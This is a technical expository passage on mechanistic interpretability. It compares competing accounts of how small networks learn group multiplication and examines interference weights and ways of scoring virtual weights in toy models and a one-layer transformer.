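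The weights were a rougher guide to how many neurons the network uses. Judged by the size of their outgoing weights, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were effectively in use after ordinary training. When Sager and colleagues instead deleted each neuron in turn (zero ablation) and measured the effect on the correct answer's logit, the effective number was about 108. Zero ablation was misleading in networks trained with a different form of weight decay, where 20 to 50 neurons were active on every input and added a constant offset to all the logits. Judged by zero ablation, these were some of the most important neurons in the layer, but replacing them with their average activation changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

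## Group multiplication: three explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is the simplest of a family of tasks in which a network learns the multiplication table of a group. Three teams trained nearly the same small network on a harder task in the family, multiplying permutations, and published three different explanations of how it works. Each team had found a real pattern in the weights. The disagreement can't be due to a poor sample, because the network has only 14,400 possible inputs and anyone can run it on all of them.

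### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A permutation rearranges objects in numbered places. The product $xy$ of two permutations means doing $y$ first and then $x$. The order can change the result. Starting from the cards A B C, exchanging the cards in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 gives B C A, while doing these exchanges in the opposite order gives C A B.

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. One member leaves every member unchanged when combined with it, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and $(xy)z$ always equals $x(yz)$. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called $S_5$.

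A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The 24 permutations that leave place 5 alone are a subgroup, since doing two of them in a row still leaves place 5 alone. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed permutation gives a coset. For the subgroup above, if the fixed permutation acts second, the coset contains every permutation that moves the object in place 5 to one particular place. If it acts first, the coset contains every permutation that moves the object in one particular place to place 5. Either way, the 120 permutations divide into five cosets of 24.

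A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the members, $\rho(xy) = \rho(x)\rho(y)$. If three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the plane, which a 2 × 2 matrix can carry out. The sign representation assigns each permutation a single number, 1 if it is made of an even number of exchanges and −1 otherwise.

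A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones that act on separate directions. For five objects, the 5 × 5 matrices that reorder a vector's entries do split, because they all leave (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional standard representation, where the counterpart of the triangle is a shape with five evenly spaced corners. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. They correspond to the frequencies in modular addition, since any list with one number per permutation is a sum of seven pieces, one for each representation. The squares of the dimensions add up to 120, the number of permutations.

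The network receives two permutations $x$ and $y$ and gives a logit to each possible answer $z$. It has one hidden layer, usually of 128 neurons:

$$f(z\mid x,y) = w_b(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{128} w_u^i(z)\,\text{ReLU}\big[w_l^i(x) + w_r^i(y)\big]$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each neuron has three lists of 120 numbers, one each for the left input, the right input and the answers. The remaining list, $w_b$, contains a fixed bias for each answer.

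### The network as a matrix multiplier

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network looks up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ in its input weights, multiplies them in its neurons to get $\rho(xy)$, and uses its output weights to compute

$$\text{logit}(z) = \operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(xy)\,\rho(z^{-1})\big)$$

Here $z^{-1}$ undoes $z$, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $z$ is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that $z$ and $xy$ move to the same place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and a wrong one scores at most 2.

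In the network they studied most closely, 93% of the variance of the input weights was in the standard representation and 7% was in the sign representation. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, 7 used only the sign representation, and 2 were always off. Two trace formulas, one per representation, explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits, and replacing the real logits with these formulas lowered the test loss by 70%.

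Chughtai and colleagues also ablated directions in the neurons' activations. Deleting the directions that carry $\rho(xy)$ for the standard representation raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from uniform guessing. Deleting the directions for $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ made no difference. The same analysis held up on seven groups, in both this architecture and a transformer.

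The multiplication had the weakest support. A neuron adds two numbers and cuts off the sum at zero, and it isn't obvious how that multiplies matrices. For the sign representation, the matrices are single numbers, and two neurons with opposite signs are enough. Together they compute $|s_x - s_y|$, which equals $1 - s_x s_y$ when each sign is 1 or −1. Chughtai and colleagues had no similar derivation for the standard representation. The $\rho(xy)$ terms made up only 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons, and another 12.1% fitted none of the expected terms. The researchers guessed that this 12.1% was a side effect of multiplying with a single cut-off.

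### The network as a set of coset tests

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on the permutations of six objects. One neuron's input before the cut-off took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a 20-member subgroup. The researchers then tested every neuron against every subgroup ($S_5$ has 156 subgroups). For each pair, they summed the variances of the neuron's input within the cosets and divided by its total variance. Over 99% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and the vast majority of those scored below 10⁻⁶, so the input to these neurons was almost constant on each coset.

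One of their examples is a neuron that helps determine whether the product moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The right input $y$ moves that object to some place $j$. The left input $x$ brings to place 1 whatever is in some place $k$. The product moves the object from 5 to 1 exactly when $j = k$. The neuron's weights are:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for $x$, if $k$ is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
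| Weight for $y$, if $j$ is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two weights cancel only when $j = k$. When the neuron is active, the product cannot be in the coset, and the neuron's output weights favour the answers outside it. The cut-off removes negative sums, so Stander and colleagues concluded that other neurons with different weights must cover those cases. There are 25 such questions, one for each starting place and destination, and their answers together identify a permutation.

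Removing the neurons that did not fit any subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. In the other two it fell to 99% and 98%.

Stander and colleagues also argued directly against the matrix account. They could not find the matrices in the weights, or any sign that the neurons multiply them, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. The matrix account also doesn't imply that neurons should be constant on cosets. Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%, while the correlation was near zero for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type. Neurons in this second group often share a representation, so the representation alone doesn't determine how a neuron affects the logits.

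But we can't tell from the logits alone whether a network multiplies matrices or counts cosets, because the traces in them fit both accounts. Two permutations share a coset of the kind in the example whenever they move the same object to the same place, so the number of shared cosets is one more than the trace in the standard representation.

### A structure that implies both patterns

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, looked at which combination of matrix entries each neuron uses. They found that the weights of a neuron have the form

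$$w_l(x) = b^\top\rho(x)\,a,\qquad w_r(y) = -a^\top\rho(y)\,b',\qquad w_u(z) = -b^\top\rho(z)\,b'$$

up to scale. The vectors $b$ and $b'$ come from a finite set that the matrices $\rho$ only permute, which Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set. For the standard representation it is the set of five corners. The vector $a$ is the same for all neurons in a circuit, and the circuit has a neuron for every pair $(b, b')$.

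This form explains Stander and colleagues' example. Let $v_j$ be the height of corner $j$ along $a$. If $y$ moves the object to place $j$, the weight for $y$ is $-v_j$, and the weight for $x$ is $v_k$. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are possible heights of the five corners. The neuron is constant on cosets because its weight depends only on where a single corner goes. It stays within one representation because $b^\top\rho(x)a$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(x)$.

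The circuit for the standard representation has 25 neurons. For any $x$ and $y$, each of the 25 combinations of places $(j, k)$ belongs to exactly one neuron, whose activation is $\text{ReLU}(v_k - v_j)$. So every input produces the same 25 activations, but in different neurons. If the corners have length 1, an active neuron adds a quarter of its activation to the logit of every answer outside its coset and subtracts its full activation from the logit of every answer inside it.

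The right answer lies only in the cosets of neurons with $j = k$, which output zero, so nothing is subtracted from its score. A wrong answer puts at least two objects in the wrong place. The differences $v_k - v_j$ over its five objects add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one is positive and lowers the answer's score. With the heights above, the smallest reduction comes from confusing two neighbouring heights, and is 1.25 × 2 = 2.5. The right answer therefore scores 2.5 more than the closest wrong answer on all 14,400 inputs. This calculation doesn't multiply any matrices, and the circuit doesn't need a second neuron for each coset, because the complete set of 25 compensates for the cut-off.

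For a single list of weights, having the ρ-set form is equivalent to lying in one representation and being constant on cosets. Chughtai's and Stander's teams had each described one of these two properties in individual neurons. Neither had the shared direction $a$ or the complete set of pairs, which are needed to show that the neurons add up to the right answer. For instance, many choices of weights that fit the coset account would cancel when $j = k$, but some would also leave the sum close to zero for other inputs, so the network would perform poorly. The coset account also omits the bias term and gives little detail about the output weights.

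The ρ-set account also explains a result that surprised Chughtai and colleagues. They trained 50 networks on $S_5$ and found that the standard representation appeared much more often than another four-dimensional one, the standard representation multiplied by the sign, even though the second performs better for the same total size of weights. The smallest ρ-set of the second has ten vectors instead of five, so a complete circuit takes 100 neurons instead of 25. Across the representations of $S_5$, how often networks learn a representation follows the size of its smallest ρ-set, not its dimension.

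### Interventions that could not tell the accounts apart

Before Wu and colleagues' paper, the strongest evidence for cosets seemed to be a set of interventions. Stander and colleagues used their account to predict how the networks would react to several changes, then made each change to all 128 networks and averaged the results, which matched the predictions. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53, which can't use the coset algorithm. The size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, and 53 is prime, so the only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only 0.

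| Change | $S_5$: accuracy | $S_5$: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip the sign of one embedding | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Flip the signs of both | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
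| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

The modulo 53 networks start from a higher loss because Wu and colleagues trained them for fewer steps. Every change moves the results in the same direction in both groups.

Swapping the embeddings should ruin any network that treats its left and right inputs differently, as every correct network for permutations must. In the ρ-set circuit, as in networks for modular addition, only the $\tfrac12|u|$ part of $\text{ReLU}(u)$ reaches the logits, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles them. If the network already gives the right answers, that makes it more confident and lowers the loss. Doubling the logits roughly squares a small loss, and 0.071 squared is 0.005, close to the 0.0045 in the table. The absolute value test had looked like better evidence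 than the swap because Stander and colleagues considered the drop in loss very strange and thought that the matrix account could not predict it.

The sign flips have the same explanation. Reversing both signs turns $u$ into $-u$, which has the same absolute value, so nothing changes. Reversing one sign turns a sum into a difference. These results show that a network relies on $|u|$, as several algorithms do, including the pizza algorithm for modular addition.

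An intervention supports an account only to the extent that rival accounts predict a different result. This also weakens the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues' ablations. Deleting the $\rho(xy)$ directions ruins the network, but those directions also contain the information about which cosets contain $xy$, so a network using a coset algorithm would fail just as badly. The correlation between output weights was better evidence, even though it involves no intervention, because the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. But it does not distinguish cosets from ρ-sets, because neurons with the same pair $(b, b')$ have the same output weights up to scale.

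Loosening the definition of a coset extends the coset explanation to addition modulo 53. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as the set of inputs on which a neuron is positive, and count exact cosets as a special case. But Stander and colleagues' account required the two weights to cancel exactly when the product lies in a coset of a real subgroup, and no network can do that modulo 53. A definition broad enough to cover both groups also makes the interventions less informative, because more algorithms fit it.

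### Earning a guarantee from an explanation

Wu and colleagues used a different test, the compact proof. The most certain way to find a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. If an explanation of the network is right, a program should be able to use it to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced the idea on small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers, and found that tighter guarantees went with more faithful explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method measures an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, since a good explanation should give both a tight guarantee and a short computation.

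For group multiplication the program works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which its logit for the right answer beats every wrong one.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones, using only the differences between their weights and some cheap facts about the activations.
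4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. On those pairs the real network must be right.

The program must never give a bound above the true accuracy, even when given a false explanation, so a wrong explanation can only lower the bound. Running the network on every input takes on the order of 128 × 120³ ≈ 221 million multiplications, whereas the program's work grows with 128 × 120² ≈ 1.8 million. In the ρ-set account, the margin is the same for all inputs, so one run of the idealised network is enough for step 2. The program took 0.75 seconds on average and the full check took 2.20 seconds.

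Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and computed the bounds:

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% |
| Coset account | 0% |
| ρ-set account, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| ρ-set account, the 55% of networks that it fits | 91.7% |

The program guaranteed close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others, which is why the average was 50.4%. The 45% of networks that the account did not fit had one of two defects. In some, the vector $a$ differed between neurons, and these networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, as if training had settled on a poor solution. In others, some of the pairs $(b, b')$ were missing. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum in some other way.

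The 91.7% needs a qualification, since Wu and colleagues identified the two defects by studying the networks that got poor bounds. But both defects can be seen in the weights without looking at the bound, and either one breaks the argument that the margin is the same for every input. The account is also supported, for the networks it fits, by the fact that the loss fell in every case when Wu and colleagues replaced all of those networks' weights with the idealised ones. The timing comparison leaves out the search for each neuron's representation and ρ-set. The clustering step in that search was fragile enough that they ran it several times and kept the best result.

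A bound of 0% does not show that an explanation is false. The coset account got 0% on every network, including those for which the ρ-set account got nearly 100%, yet neurons in all 100 networks were constant on cosets. The coset account doesn't settle the exact values of the weights, so the program had to assume the worst about everything left open, and the resulting error limit was larger than the margin. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A better translation of the informal explanation into a program might give a better bound. The work on small transformers ran into a related obstacle because the parts of the weights that look like noise have to be treated as if they all pushed in the worst direction, and these errors compound.

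A bound on accuracy also doesn't carry over to other measures. Wu and colleagues tried to bound the loss with the same technique and got no useful bound. Their account was also less successful on other groups, failing to fit 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

All the $S_5$ networks pass the two tests that the earlier teams relied on, since their neurons lie in a single representation and are constant on cosets. But Wu and colleagues say that only the program's failure to produce a guarantee made them realize they did not understand some of these networks. So a network can show both patterns even when nobody has worked out its algorithm.

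### Which representations training selects

Networks trained on identical data can use different representations. In Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs on $S_5$, most networks used two representations, typically the sign and the standard, but some used more, and none used the six-dimensional one. An analysis of one network's weights therefore can't show which representations another network uses, even if both compute the answer in the same general way.

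He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since proved part of this in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, which extends their earlier analysis of modular addition to any finite group. They showed that, from almost every random start, each neuron ends up in a single irreducible representation (along with its mirror image, if it has complex entries). Within that representation, each list of weights reduces to a product of two vectors, like $a$ and $b$ above, and the lists line up so that the output weights match the product of the two input weights. Wu and colleagues had observed both properties in trained networks. The theorem doesn't imply that the vectors $b$ belong to a finite set or that neurons share the same $a$, so it doesn't explain cosets or how the neurons combine.

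The proof assumes that the activation function is the square of the input instead of ReLU and that the network trains on the whole multiplication table. It also relies on an approximation that holds while the logits are small, so it doesn't cover grokking.

Which representation a neuron selects is harder to determine, and He and colleagues do so only for groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. For these groups, under a further technical condition, a neuron is equally likely to select any representation except the trivial one. If the phases of the weights are already aligned, the neuron selects the representation that starts out strongest, as with frequencies in modular addition, and that representation's lead grows exponentially.

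For other groups there are only experiments, and they don't obviously agree. He and colleagues found that neurons trained on permutations of four objects learned higher-dimensional representations more often, although lower-dimensional ones could in principle fit the task better. They attribute this to the random starting network, where high-dimensional representations tend to have larger coefficients and therefore an advantage. In Chughtai and colleagues' ReLU networks on $S_5$, the six-dimensional representation never appeared. The two studies differ in activation function, training procedure and what they count (neurons in one case, networks in the other), so their results may not conflict. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still describes the choice of representations as something researchers discover only after training.

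## Large connections that do nothing or do harm

The teams that studied group multiplication disagreed about how to interpret the patterns in the weights, but they agreed that those patterns affected the answers. In a language model, it is often unclear whether a pattern in the weights affects the output at all. A language model learns many unrelated associations with a limited number of weights, and some of its largest connections are side effects of other connections. On ordinary text, these side effects do nothing or make the predictions slightly worse.

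### Side effects inside an attention head

Attention heads gave an early sign of the problem, since a head that supports "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also support "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues express this as a restriction on the head's effect, which involves an earlier token $a$, the current token $b$ and a candidate next token $c$:

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$$

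The first factor is the attention from $b$ to $a$, and the second is the OV entry, so the product of the two wanted effects always equals the product of the two unwanted effects. If the head raises the logits for "in mind" and "at bay" by 4 each, the two unwanted boosts must multiply to 16. They could be 4 and 4, or 1 and 16, but they can't both be small.

Elhage and colleagues often saw such cases in one-layer models. They thought the tradeoff probably helped the model overall, but they did not measure how much these cases raise the loss. They also expected other parts of a larger model to hide some of the effect.

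### Three features in two dimensions

The restriction on heads comes from splitting attention into two circuits. A more general one applies to every connection that passes through the residual stream. Suppose a network has to carry three features through two dimensions and recover each at the other end. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\;0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\;0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\;-0.87)$$

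If the network reads each feature with the same direction that it used for writing, the virtual weights are the dot products of these vectors:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The task requires only the 1s on the diagonal, which pass each feature on to itself, but no choice of directions can make all the other entries 0. Any table of connections that goes through two dimensions has rank at most 2, so at least one of its three rows is a combination of the others. That isn't true of a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

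Whether the extra connections matter depends on the input. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A cut-off at zero removes the negative values, which leaves exactly the right result. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both come out at half their proper strength. When two features never occur together, a connection between them causes no error, so shrinking it would not reduce the training error.

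More features make overlaps unavoidable on a larger scale. For $n$ features that pass through $d$ dimensions and keep ones on the diagonal, the typical size (root mean square) of the other entries is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

For three features in two dimensions this gives 0.5, so the arrangement above is the best possible by this measure. For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions it gives only 0.06, but every feature has 4,095 such connections, and some will be well above the typical size. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 neurons in the earlier layers for every dimension of the stream, and about 100 more in the later layers, which read from the stream.

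### Interference weights in a toy model

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained networks on a larger version of this example. One network squeezed 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and tried to recover them:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The note is informal, and Olah and colleagues ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

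Interference can be defined in two main ways. Under the first, it is the difference between an observed weight and an ideal weight, which is roughly the weight the network would have if it did not need to compress its features. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone doesn't raise the loss. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have about 100 trillion possible connections.

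Training a second network from a different random start also helps distinguish useful weights from interference weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

In this network the useful weights were also larger, so a size cut-off would have worked fairly well. It would work less well in real models, because an earlier study of a one-layer language model had found a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) whose useful and apparently useless connections overlapped in size. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues gave the toy network the harder job of applying a random table of connections between 128 features while passing them through 16 dimensions. The two kinds of weight then overlapped in size, but the resemblance to real models disappeared when the network was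 trained to convergence.

Another variant had two sets of 100 features that never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. This is consistent with training doing little to constrain weights between features that never occur together.

Olah and colleagues suspect that people who want to know what a model has learned to do can mostly ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. Inputs from outside the training distribution can combine features that never occurred together during training. One hypothesis is that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network.

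### A small transformer with 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on English text and computer code. The model has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact.

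They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out every connection between the model's inputs, features and logits. The 5,120 inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions in the text.

| Connection | Size of the table | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position → logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature → logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
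| Attended token or position → logit | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Current token or position → feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Attended token or position → feature | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Attention score between two inputs (QK) | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

This turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The expanded model gives the same outputs as the original once the transcoder's error is added back.

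In Turner and colleagues' main example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The direct path from the current input gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION", but "E" has the highest total because all three score it fairly high. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the logits is for "utions", which makes no sense after "IN" and never follows it in the training text.

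### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big], \qquad \text{Var}_p(a) = \sum_j p_j a_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j p_j a_j\Big)^2$$

- $a_j$ is the amount that the weight adds to the logit of token $j$ at one position in the text.
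- $p_j$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $j$ there.
- $\text{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of the added amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability. It is zero if the weight raises all logits equally, which softmax ignores. It is close to zero if the weight affects only tokens that the model considers practically impossible.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all positions in the data, including those where the weight has no effect.
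- The factor ½ makes the result an approximation to the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. The matrix that turns small changes in the logits into this variance is the Fisher information matrix, so Turner and colleagues call the score Fisher effectiveness.

For a weight that goes to a single logit $j$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

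where $s$ is the activation of the source (1 if the source is a token and it is present). Suppose one weight adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million. Its effect at that position is ½ × 9 × 0.000001, or 0.0000045. Another weight adds only 0.5, but to a token with a probability of 0.3. Its effect is ½ × 0.25 × 0.21, or 0.026, which is nearly 6,000 times as large.

Helpfulness is the average change in loss when somebody ablates the weight. It is positive if the loss rises. For weights that go to the logits it has an exact formula:

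$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s w\,\mathbf{1}[j\text{ comes next}]\Big]$$

For a positive weight, the first term is negative, because raising the logit of $j$ takes probability away from every other token. The second term offsets this only at positions where $j$ comes next. Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, the second term is always zero there, and the weight increases the loss every time "IN" appears.

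The two scores are closely related. When $sw$ is small, expanding the logarithm gives

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[s w\,(\mathbf{1}[j\text{ comes next}] - p_j)\big] + \text{effectiveness}(w)$$

Training adjusts 2.9 million numbers that together determine 331 million virtual weights, so an individual virtual weight can keep the wrong sign if changing it would damage others. If training could adjust every virtual weight separately, it would drive the first term to zero, and each weight would be about as helpful as it is effective.

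Computing effectiveness for all the weights took one pass over 537 million tokens. Helpfulness is much harder to measure, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and the average is close to zero. For weights that don't go to the logits, measuring it also takes a lot of computation. Turner and colleagues therefore measured helpfulness only for their worked examples and for random samples of weights, using a billion tokens for the samples.

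### When the largest weights mislead

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". It is harmful, but only slightly, because other connections push "utions" down. Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible upper-case continuations of "IN". The correct continuation was in the weights, but it was not at the top when they were sorted by size.

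For the token "IN", the size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its effectiveness, partly because the weights are similar in size. The median virtual weight is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is about a ten-thousandth of the maximum.

For other parts of the model, the largest weights are the useful ones. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights go to the East Asian full stop and to tokens that contain the first bytes of Chinese characters, and its largest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". These weights help substantially, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same list.

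One feature is for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to Arabic-script tokens. Most of these weights are ineffective or harmful. Ranking all the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script ones down the list, but some harmful weights remain high among the helpful ones.

The feature that was hardest to interpret from the size of its weights turns on at line breaks in blocks of program declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also affects the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way. The two effects add up to a nearly constant amount, at most about 30% of what the feature needs to turn on, so the large weights don't show that the feature tracks position. The weight from the line-break token itself is one of many weak positive ones, and the strongest negative weights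 come from other kinds of whitespace.

The weights from the whitespace tokens and the line break had the most effect, and they led to a better explanation of the feature. Attention carries a signal to the feature when the text contains signs of code, such as "public" and ");". This signal is about equally strong at line breaks and at other whitespace. The negative weights then cancel it everywhere except at line breaks. A researcher who looked only for large positive connections would have missed this cancellation.

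### How many weights matter

Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness to see how effectiveness relates to helpfulness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. In the middle range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Size alone separated helpful from harmful weights much less consistently.

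They then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they had kept out of training:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), compared with 8.32 for uniform guessing, so removing 70% of the weights loses about 0.2% of the model's improvement over guessing. Effectiveness was a much better guide to pruning than weight size at every level. But removing 99% of the weights, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, badly damaged the predictions.

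In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The first figure probably overstates how much there is to explain, because most of the averages are very close to zero, and random error would make the measured average positive about half the time for a weight whose true average effect was zero. Turner and colleagues found that tens of percent of the weights were helpful even when they counted only statistically significant cases, but with a billion tokens, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant.

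About 2.4% of the weights (about 8 million) account for 90% of the summed helpfulness, and 13.6% (about 45 million) account for 99%. Either set contains more numbers to interpret than the original model has. These sums assume that removing many weights together has the same effect as adding up the effects of removing each one alone, which may not be true.

The model's loss was still falling when training stopped. In the toy networks, the amount of training changed how useful and interference weights were distributed, so a fully trained transformer might have different proportions of the two.

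### The choice of basis

Turner and colleagues suspect that no better way of scoring weights would produce a much sparser model. Pruning by effectiveness starts to noticeably hurt performance at about the density that would remain if they kept only the weights they had directly measured as helpful. They think the problem is the basis, the set of tokens and features that the connections link. A computation that needs many connections in one basis may need few in another.

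Suppose that each of 50 tokens that end a word makes each of 50 tokens that begin a word more likely. Connecting the individual tokens directly takes 2,500 connections, all of them helpful. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes one connection, plus 100 to link the tokens to their groups. Pruning the 2,500 connections would never reveal this simpler rule. The transcoder may also be part of the problem, since some of its features respond to several unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably each do more than one job.

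This conjecture is reasonable, but Turner and colleagues did not find a better basis, and the model may still depend on millions of small associations. Interference is better established than this explanation of the density, because "IN" and "utions" are both tokens, so their connection does not depend on whether the transcoder found the right features.

Some researchers think that the network's own neurons are a better basis than learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed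 two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition.

If these researchers are right, finding understandable units becomes much easier, but interference between the units could remain. Neurons in different layers still communicate through a stream with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so the rank limit applies to their virtual weights too. How much this matters depends on how many independent connections the network needs. Other approaches change the units or the training. Some train networks to have few nonzero weights, some decompose the parameters themselves, and *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* masks most virtual weights so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones.

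### Reweighting connections by co-activation

Large models have too many connections to measure the effect of each one on the loss. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a method that takes less computation and relies on how often features are active together. They replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer research model, they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that makes the model say the name of a game. Many of these connections had no clear relation to games.

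They therefore multiplied each virtual weight $V_{ij}$, from source feature $i$ to target feature $j$, by a statistic of the two activations $a_i$ and $a_j$. The simpler version, expected residual attribution (ERA), is the average amount that the source adds to the target while the target is active:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so the second version gives more weight to cases where the target is strongly active. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

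$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

A connection between two features that are never active together has a TWERA score of 0, however large its virtual weight. When Ameisen and colleagues re-sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. Some sensible connections, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, were near the top in both rankings.

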